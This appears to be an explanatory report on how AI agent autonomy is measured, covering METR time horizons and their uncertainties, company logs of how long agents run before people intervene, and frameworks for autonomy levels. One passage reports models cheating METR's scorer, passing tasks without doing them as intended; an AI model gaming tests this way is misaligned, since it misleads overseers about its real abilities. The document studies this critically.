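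| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | *b* | Chance on a one-hour task | Chance on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 min (24 to 109) | 0.75 | 79% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 min (52 to 159) | 0.96 | 85% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 min (27 to 170) | 0.59 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 h (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6 to 6.7) | 0.80 | 91% | 65% |

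Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. On these central estimates, Gemini would do slightly better on one-hour jobs and Opus would do better on eight-hour jobs. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable. With Opus's slope held at 0.59, moving its 50% horizon from the low end of the interval to the high end raises its chance of completing an eight-hour task from 44% to 77%.

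A 56% chance is also an average over very different tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the tasks that had mixed results, but not with those it always failed.

### What the horizon is not

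METR says the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may never work for close to 12 hours. Metavert reproduces METR's numbers with their intervals but still makes the mistake of introducing METR as measuring "how long an AI system can work independently" before it needs human intervention.

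METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks are closer to what a new hire or a freelancer could do with no knowledge of the project, and most jobs involve other people and results that no automatic scorer can check. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check. Many people still read the horizon as a forecast about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce.

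Kwa tried to correct several misreadings in a January 2026 note for METR. He defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, where "serial" means work that one person would have to do in order. His other points are mostly about how far the number carries:

- **Other kinds of work.** Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
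- **Delegation.** A 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- **Human help.** Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. Even if an agent needs half as many interventions, its failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to sort out.
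- **Very long projects.** All METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require collaboration.

Some jobs would need a 98% horizon. The formula puts it at about one minute for Opus 4.6, but that figure is too unreliable to use because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, and the middle of the data largely determines both. METR's entire suite has 228 tasks, while Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than one in a hundred broken or unfair.

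### How much depends on METR's choices

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how other reasonable modelling choices would change its results. It had just corrected a mistake that made all the curves slightly too flat and raised recent models' 50% horizons by as much as a quarter. Opus 4.6's horizon was the most sensitive to modelling choices because it was closest to the upper end of the test.

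| Choice | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as passed | About 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for errors and leave out published tasks | 5 h 20 min |

The second row gives the model better results than it really achieved, yet its 50% horizon, the headline figure, is three hours shorter. A logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours, which someone who wants reliable work would consider a big improvement.

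Opus 4.6's time horizon drops when the published tasks are left out, which raises the suspicion that the model had seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of research-engineering tasks that involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR thinks the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

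A more basic problem is that the human times are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably include several whose length METR has overestimated, which would make the best models look better than they are.

Another correction, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), raised horizons instead, by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler took account of the people who tried a task and failed, since a failure after several hours is evidence that the task is long. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

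The growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon, and in ErnestScribbler's variations the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would change the doubling time, because it would change the horizons of new models but not those of old ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

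Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents equal progress. They used the data to estimate how hard tasks of each human length are for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of length. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, and then rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result weakens the idea that human time is an even measure of difficulty, especially for the models of 2023 and 2024.

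### Beyond 16 hours

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks took people that long. The 17.4 hours in the table therefore mainly indicates that the model exceeded the range the test could measure reliably.

In June METR gave up on getting a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model kept cheating, meaning that it passed the scorer without doing the task as intended. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Other models have cheated too, and in an earlier METR review, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

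In November, METR published a replacement test with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected models to handle tasks that take a person about 24 hours by the end of the year, and thought there was only a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

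The new suite solves the shortage of long tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. Hiring several engineers to spend a week or more on each task would be very expensive, and many of them would fail. If the new estimates are no better than METR's old ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors of this kind but doesn't correct a tendency to guess too high.

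METR also added work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But there are still too few such tasks to support a trend line.

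### The same models at work

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would still sometimes need help with a morning's work. If its slope is 0.8, like that of Mythos Preview, the formula gives it an 89% chance of success on a three-hour task.

OpenAI's figures from its own staff are much lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The share varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is subtitled "The jagged frontier", a common phrase for this unevenness.

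Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that the well-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that the 80% horizon for real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The longer figures in Naam's comparison are his estimates from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, not METR measurements. His critics also point out that METR can remove impossible tasks from its tests, while employees give agents such tasks without knowing it. An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to this. If a quarter of the requests of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time, and so would have no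 80% horizon.

The two kinds of data also differ in whether agents can get help. In METR's test nobody helps the agent, so every success is unattended. At OpenAI, a researcher who supplies one useful fact two hours into a job makes it an assisted job, even if the agent would eventually have found the fact alone. The 54% of tasks that agents didn't finish without help may therefore include some near misses as well as complete failures.

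### The Remote Labor Index

Whereas METR starts from tasks it can score, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that somebody has paid for. The index's score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. It therefore measures acceptable work directly and doesn't depend on the agent's run time or the professional's hours.

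The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra's results depend heavily on the test. METR's headline figure for its time horizon is about a working week, yet it failed almost four in five freelance projects. The two results are compatible because METR's figure comes mostly from software tasks with a definite right answer, whereas a freelance client can reject work that has no identifiable error. Freelance projects are also scored pass or fail, so one that needs five minutes of repair gets the same score as one that must be completely redone.

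A 41.3% success rate could already be useful to a client. By the delegation formula, handing over a project saves time if describing it and reviewing the result take less than 41.3% of the time needed to do it by hand. The client would still have to check every result, since most would not be good enough.

Freelance work is also easier to hand over than most office work. A client who hires a stranger has to write down what she wants and supply the files, so she has already done part of the delegating. An employee's tasks more often depend on last week's meeting or on knowing which colleague to ask. To that extent, the index is biased, like METR's tests, towards work that an outsider can do.

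### A business with no finishing line

METR's tasks and freelance projects end when the agent delivers something, and a fast agent can deliver early. In a simulated business, the agent has to keep the business going. In the vending-machine simulation that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, there is always more stock to order, and the natural measure is profit. Profit depends on the agent's decisions, however long each one takes, so slowing the program down wouldn't raise it.

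Such a test can therefore detect failures that develop over a long run. An agent that orders too much stock in one simulated week still has the excess in the next, and one that misreads a delivery date may base a series of later decisions on the mistake. Average profit can hide the occasional run in which a capable model gets stuck, and an owner with only one business would care a great deal about how often that happens.

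Profit can't be converted into human hours, though, so we can't place the result on METR's scale. A simulation also has a limited set of customers, suppliers and accidents, and an agent may do well by learning how the simulator behaves. In a real shop, the owner would probably notice after a few days that the agent had stopped ordering drinks.

### Help from a person partway

None of these scores measures what an agent could do with a little help. Kwa writes that a three-year horizon could mean an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. He concludes that there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which a person and an agent exchange messages during the work.

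The omission affects which agents do well. Suppose METR turned the retailer's 40 import scripts into a task, with an automatic scorer that required all 40 to be correct. The agent that stopped to ask about refunds in Cardiff and Dundee would fail because nobody would reply. An agent that guessed would pass if it guessed correctly.

A test that includes a person needs a different design, because the person's skill affects the result and the test must also count their time. METR ran a small pilot of this kind, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

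## How long do agents in use run before a person steps in?

In everyday use, an agent typically runs for about a minute before it stops and waits for its user, though a small share of runs last an hour or more. These figures come mostly from companies' logs of their own products. Unlike METR's tests, the logs cover work in which people approve commands, answer questions and stop runs that go wrong.

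### Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sets of data. The first came from Claude Code, where nearly all the work is programming. Anthropic can follow whole sessions there, so it timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The second came from Anthropic's public interface, through which other companies' software calls its models. This data covers thousands of different agents, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same run, so it drew a random sample of 998,481 single tool calls. It had its model Claude judge each one in context, including whether a person seemed to be involved.

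The median turn length in Claude Code was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has since fallen somewhat.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

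New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose one in 500 turns by experienced users lasts over 45 minutes, and none by new users do. If each group accounts for half of all turns, one turn in 1,000 is that long, and the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If the number of turns by new users then triples, only one turn in 2,000 is that long, and the percentile drops. A change in the mix of users could also raise it.

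A person may also be involved throughout a long turn. Anthropic says a turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, but does not list routine approvals. So a programmer could apparently approve 30 commands during a 40-minute turn, and it would still count as 40 minutes.

### Approving in advance and interrupting

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of their sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users still supervise the agent, and they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

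The two rates can rise together because users who stop reviewing each command supervise by interrupting instead. A user who reviews each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she rarely needs to interrupt. If she has approved everything in advance, she can object only by stopping the agent after it has started.

Auto-approval can greatly reduce the number of decisions a person makes. If each turn contains ten actions that need approval, a user who approves them one by one makes 110 decisions in 11 turns, while a user who auto-approves everything and interrupts 9% of turns makes about one.

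Anthropic interprets the pattern as active monitoring. That is plausible for the turns people interrupted, but in the other 91% a user who watched and was satisfied looks the same as one who had walked away. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports on interviews with twelve people about what they do while an agent runs. Eleven switched to another work task, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. One had caught an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it, so some people do watch at least part of the time, though twelve interviews can't show how common this is.

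Experience may not have caused either change. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The auto-approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study appeared, they had to average about five a day, so the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

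### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by the reason for stopping. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
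|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
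| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users don't always interrupt an agent because it made a mistake. In at least 14% of interruptions, they had what they needed or wanted to do the next part themselves, much as Cruise's test drivers sometimes took the wheel only out of courtesy. A request for clarification also doesn't prove that the agent recognised its uncertainty at the right moment. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it asks.

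*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The sessions cover eight widely used agents, though about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding, because questions can be rare and still outnumber interruptions.

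In their data, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back on another 45.7% in their next message, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. Counting only interruptions would miss most of the times a person stepped in to correct the work. A language model did the sorting here too.

### The 73% of tool calls with a person involved

Claude's estimate that 73% of the sampled tool calls involved a person is probably too high. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes wrongly judged that somebody was. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, as when an agent moderates messages. At least a quarter of the calls therefore seem to have had nobody involved at the time, though a person may have reviewed some of them later in software that Anthropic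 can't see.

The sample also gives busy agents more weight. An agent that makes 500 calls to finish one job is 500 times as likely to appear as one that makes a single call, so the 73% is not a share of agents, jobs or companies.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason may be that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. These figures don't show whether it is safe to step in only when something looks wrong.

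### Is there a "deployment overhang"?

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily through several model releases. If capability alone determined how long agents ran, each release should have caused a jump, so habits, trust or the product itself probably matter too. The fall after mid-January supports the same conclusion, since the models presumably hadn't become less capable. It doesn't follow that agents would have done good work if people had let them run longer.

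A later dataset shows less steady growth. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code logs from companies that measure their software teams with Jellyfish's products. After Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length with that model rose above 150 minutes, then settled near 90. Jellyfish Research takes this as a sign that new models let agents run longer. But the figure for the previous model had already ranged from about 70 to 100 minutes, so the lasting change was small at most.

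Anthropic also contrasts its 99.9th-percentile turn, by then about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It says the two aren't directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that practice lags behind capability. A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs, so an agent that took 42 minutes over a five-hour human task would match both figures without any such lag.

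The remaining evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models also improved over those months, and a better agent needs less help. If that explains the drop, use was keeping up with capability, which is almost the opposite of an overhang.

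An overhang is plausible, but these data don't establish it. Testing it would require giving similar jobs to similar users, letting some of the agents run longer before stopping, and comparing the accepted results and the total human time. The length of a typical turn is weak evidence either way, because many requests are small. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18% of prompts, and such a request wouldn't take an hour even if the user trusted the agent more.

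### Who makes the decisions

Run time doesn't show who decided what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also separated planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change.

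On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The retailer's programmer would fit this pattern. She decided that one module should replace 40 scripts and that nothing should touch the live database, and the agent decided almost everything about how to write the module.

The average gives every decision the same weight, so choosing a file name counts as much as the more important choice to leave the live database alone. The classifier can count only decisions that appear in the transcript, so it would miss any that the user settled with a colleague beforehand.

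A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per user message. It took about eight when people kept control of execution and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions. Sessions with apparent novices averaged about five actions per message, and those with apparent experts about 12. Experts also reached verified success, meaning success with evidence such as passing tests, more than twice as often as novices.

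Users rated as more expert delegated more, even when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and a similar estimated value. This doesn't establish that expertise lets people delegate more, because the model judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely users gave instructions and whether they corrected Claude. A user who had a clear task that day might look more expert than she is.

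### Logs from other companies

GitHub Copilot's coding agent shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 million turns by 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds. The average was 396 seconds, slightly above the 90th percentile, so more than nine in ten turns were shorter than average.

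Some runs were long because tools failed and the agent kept retrying. This happened in about 9% of turns, which had a median of 36 calls to the model, compared with four or five across all turns.

Liu and colleagues also report that agents initiated 87% of the calls to the model. This figure mostly reflects how they define a turn rather than how independently the agents work. The user's message triggers the first call in a turn, and every later call counts as the agent's own. Because the dataset has about eight calls per turn, the agent initiates roughly seven in eight, whether or not a person approves what it does.

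In sessions with more than one turn, the agent was stopped between turns for a median of 80% of the session, while the user was reading, thinking or away. Longer runs would not help much if the work is mainly delayed by the user.

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published logs in *TraceLab* of 43 developers' day-to-day use of Claude Code and Codex, including their own. The agents took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request, although the median request involved only two tool calls. If a user sends a message while the agent is working, the harness delivers it with the next tool result, and Zhu and colleagues count that step as initiated by the tool. The count can therefore miss users who steer the agent during a run, making the agents appear more independent than they were.

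Other logs can have the opposite problem, because harnesses also label automatic reminders and scheduled prompts as "user" messages. In the sessions collected for *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote 75% of the messages with this label in Claude Code but only 31% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A researcher who counted them all as human input would mistake many of OpenClaw's unattended runs for a series of short, closely supervised ones.

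Jellyfish Research reports a median run of one minute, but its formula counts any activity within a single minute as one minute, so the median can't be lower. The formula also includes idle time. One of the longest runs Jellyfish examined lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another only checked something every ten minutes.

It also calls long-running agents more productive because the longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits as the shortest group. But those turns lasted over an hour and a half, while a typical one lasted about a minute, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute. At least four in five of the longest turns didn't lead to a merged pull request.

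Work that starts automatically isn't necessarily long either. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.4 million tasks on a large agent platform used for programming, office work, data analysis and automated operations. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. About 36% of the tasks started without a user's request. Their median duration was 7.6 seconds, compared with 21.1 seconds for tasks started by people. Most of the recurring automatic tasks belonged to groups that repeated at least every half hour. Many were presumably routine checks, which may help explain why they were so short.

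| Data | What is timed | Typical length | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | A turn | 45 seconds (median) | Over 45 minutes at the peak (99.9th percentile) |
| Liu and colleagues, GitHub Copilot | A turn | 63 seconds (median) | 6.5 minutes (90th percentile) |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex | A request | 4.3 minutes (average) | Over 6.4 minutes (90th percentile) |
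| Jellyfish Research, Claude Code | A run, including idle time | 1 minute (median) | 94 minutes (99.9th percentile) |
| Zheng and colleagues, tasks started by users | A task | 21.1 seconds (median) | 24.5 minutes (99th percentile) |
| Zheng and colleagues, tasks started automatically | A task | 7.6 seconds (median) | 5.1 minutes (99th percentile) |

The rows aren't a ranking of products. They use different units and different percentiles, and the users gave their agents different work.

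OpenAI publishes agents' total running time per day rather than the length of each run. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile ran several agents at once, for a total of about 71 hours a day. That equals about three agents working around the clock, but the total could come from a few very long runs or hundreds of short ones.

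OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the product unusually well, and Johnston and colleagues say these employees aren't representative. In the week they studied, 29% of employees who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time.

### Outside software

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a conversational product called Search and an agent called Computer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares cases where the same person sent nearly the same opening request to both. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. Because the requests were so similar, the difference can't come simply from people giving the agent harder jobs. However, the 26 minutes cover a whole session, which may include several messages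 from the user.

Computer paused for its user in 38% of sessions, according to Yang's post, also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. It asked for approval in 24% of sessions and asked an open clarifying question in 17%; some sessions included both. Users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, about the same rate as for Search.

Yang takes the low rate of stops as a sign that people largely trust the agent to finish, but they may also not have been watching. Someone who goes to a meeting during a 26-minute run can't stop it, even if she doesn't trust it. Most people in the matched sessions were early adopters, and the comparison leaves out requests that nobody would send to a search product.

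### Steps before a person intervenes

Companies that build agents for their own staff or customers often limit in advance how long an agent can run before a person steps in. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey respondents, 86 had a system in production or a pilot, and 60 of those answered a question about how many steps the agent took before a person intervened. The agent took at most ten steps in 68% of these systems and fewer than five in 47%.

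In interviews, teams said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agent's plans were unpredictable, and long runs took too much time. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, for example, helps clinicians get approval from insurers by checking coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. The model does each part itself but can't change the order. Another agent recommends fixes for failing computer systems, and engineers carry them out.

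Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such constraints, and that team used a sandbox with strict automatic checks. Where results were hard to verify, people checked them. An AI insurance agent's mistake may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is delayed, whereas a coding agent can run its tests immediately.

If a step is one call to the model, at least three quarters of GitHub Copilot's turns in everyday coding use would also fit within ten steps. But a Copilot turn can continue to 50 calls if the task requires it.

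The number of steps doesn't show how long an agent ran, since ten steps might take 20 seconds or an hour. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey ended in October 2025, and developers have had better models since. Many of the systems would count as workflows by Anthropic's definition, so the 68% partly reflects how broadly the respondents used the word "agent".

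### Review after the run

All these logs end at about the point where the agent stops, so they miss any later review, which may be the only time a person looks at a background agent's work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* gives a rough idea of how often such review happens in public software projects. Of 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, 56% had a human reviewer on GitHub.

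The share of pull requests with a reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, but each agent had so few that the ranking could easily change. Someone may also have read the code in a pull request that had no reviewer. A developer who works alone, for example, may check every line on her own machine and merge it without a formal review.

A finished run can also leave work that nobody uses. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code agents wrote remained in the versions users saved. The figure was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code. They note that this could mean the agents' code was better or that users examined it less closely. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line in the saved code from those sessions as in code people wrote themselves, so it is risky to treat a user's acceptance as proof of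 quality.

Cursor reports that in June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, and users merged 67% of those pull requests. Among conversations with 12 or more turns, over 80% led to a pull request, and users merged 59%. So conversations with more human input produced merged code more often, at least 47% of the time compared with roughly 22% for one-turn conversations.

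The one-turn conversations are the closest to unattended work, since the user gave only one instruction. Conversations with more human input had better results, but this doesn't prove that the input caused them. Some one-turn conversations were probably questions that didn't need a pull request, and people are more likely to keep talking to an agent when the work is going well.

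## Is autonomy a property of the agent or a choice of its designers?

A programmer who approves every command in Claude Code is involved throughout the work, while a colleague who switches on full auto-approval may hardly be involved at all, even with the same model on the same project. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue more generally that a developer can decide how much an agent involves its user even when the model, tools and environment stay the same. On this view, autonomy is a design decision and doesn't automatically rise with capability.

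Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", so it is true by definition that autonomy is a design decision. Their practical claim, that one system can do useful work at several levels of user involvement, could turn out to be false.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe the same agent at five levels of autonomy. It can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

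1. The user is an operator. She plans the research and does most of it, and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search terms when she opens a browser, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and completes lines of code while she analyses a dataset.
2. The user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She gives the agent the reading and summarising, and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis for herself. She can take over the agent's work at any time.
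3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks her which topics deserve closer reading and whether its references look reliable. She can pause it, comment and request changes, though she may have no way to take control herself.
4. The user is an approver. The agent shows her its plan without asking for comments. It contacts her when it needs a password or reaches an action that requires her approval. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm a bullet-pointed format that it has already picked.
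5. The user is an observer. The agent finds the sources, analyses the data and writes the whole report. She can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but she can't otherwise intervene.

Agents at levels 3 and 4 both ask the user questions. A level 3 agent might ask what she wants from the report, while a level 4 agent proposes something and waits for a yes or no. Based on the products available in June 2025, Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4.

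### Agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools limit its agency. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy because it runs constantly in the background of an application and does large numbers of sums without supervision. Another agent has more agency because it has many tools, but less autonomy because it keeps asking its user for feedback.

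A count of unattended work would put the calculator agent near the top, even though it can do very little.

The retailer could limit either the autonomy or the agency of the agent that found the duplicated sales file. Requiring approval before each deletion would reduce its autonomy, but a careless reviewer could still approve deleting the wrong rows. Removing its write access to the database would reduce its agency, so it could not delete any rows even with approval.

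*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts Feng and colleagues' levels into separate five-level scales for autonomy and agency. It treats whether an agent needs approval as part of autonomy, and whether its actions can be undone as part of agency. The finance manager's approval therefore doesn't make a deletion any easier to reverse, and the retailer still needs a backup to do that.

### Scales based on what a system can do

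Feng and colleagues contrast their levels with earlier frameworks, which in their view suggest that powerful models matter only at the higher levels. One of these, a 2023 proposal for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence, has six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people use no AI. At the next four, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert. It counts as an "agent" only at the top level, when it is fully autonomous, so a coding assistant that waits for approvals would not be an agent in this sense. The word "consultant" refers to the AI in the 2023 proposal but to the user in Feng and colleagues' framework.

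The proposal lists the capability each level is likely to need, but it is closer to Feng and colleagues' position than the contrast they draw suggests. Under the proposal, greater capability makes higher levels possible but does not determine which level people should use. The proposal recommends lower levels for some purposes even when higher ones are available.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) ties autonomy more closely to the system. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and adapts the six levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0, the system depends entirely on its principal, the person or group it acts for. At A.3, it can do most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs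 no oversight.

The word "can" is ambiguous here. Suppose the retailer's agent is good enough to find and delete duplicate rows without help, but the harness holds every deletion for approval. The agent might be at A.4 if "can" refers to skill, but it is closer to A.3 if "can" refers to what the agent is permitted to do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade efficacy, an agent's ability to affect its environment. They note that the same model can have very different efficacy depending on its tools and surroundings, so developers' choices matter in their framework too. But efficacy and autonomy overlap. If an AI investment adviser that could only recommend trades gains permission to place them, it has more effect on the world and also needs less human involvement.

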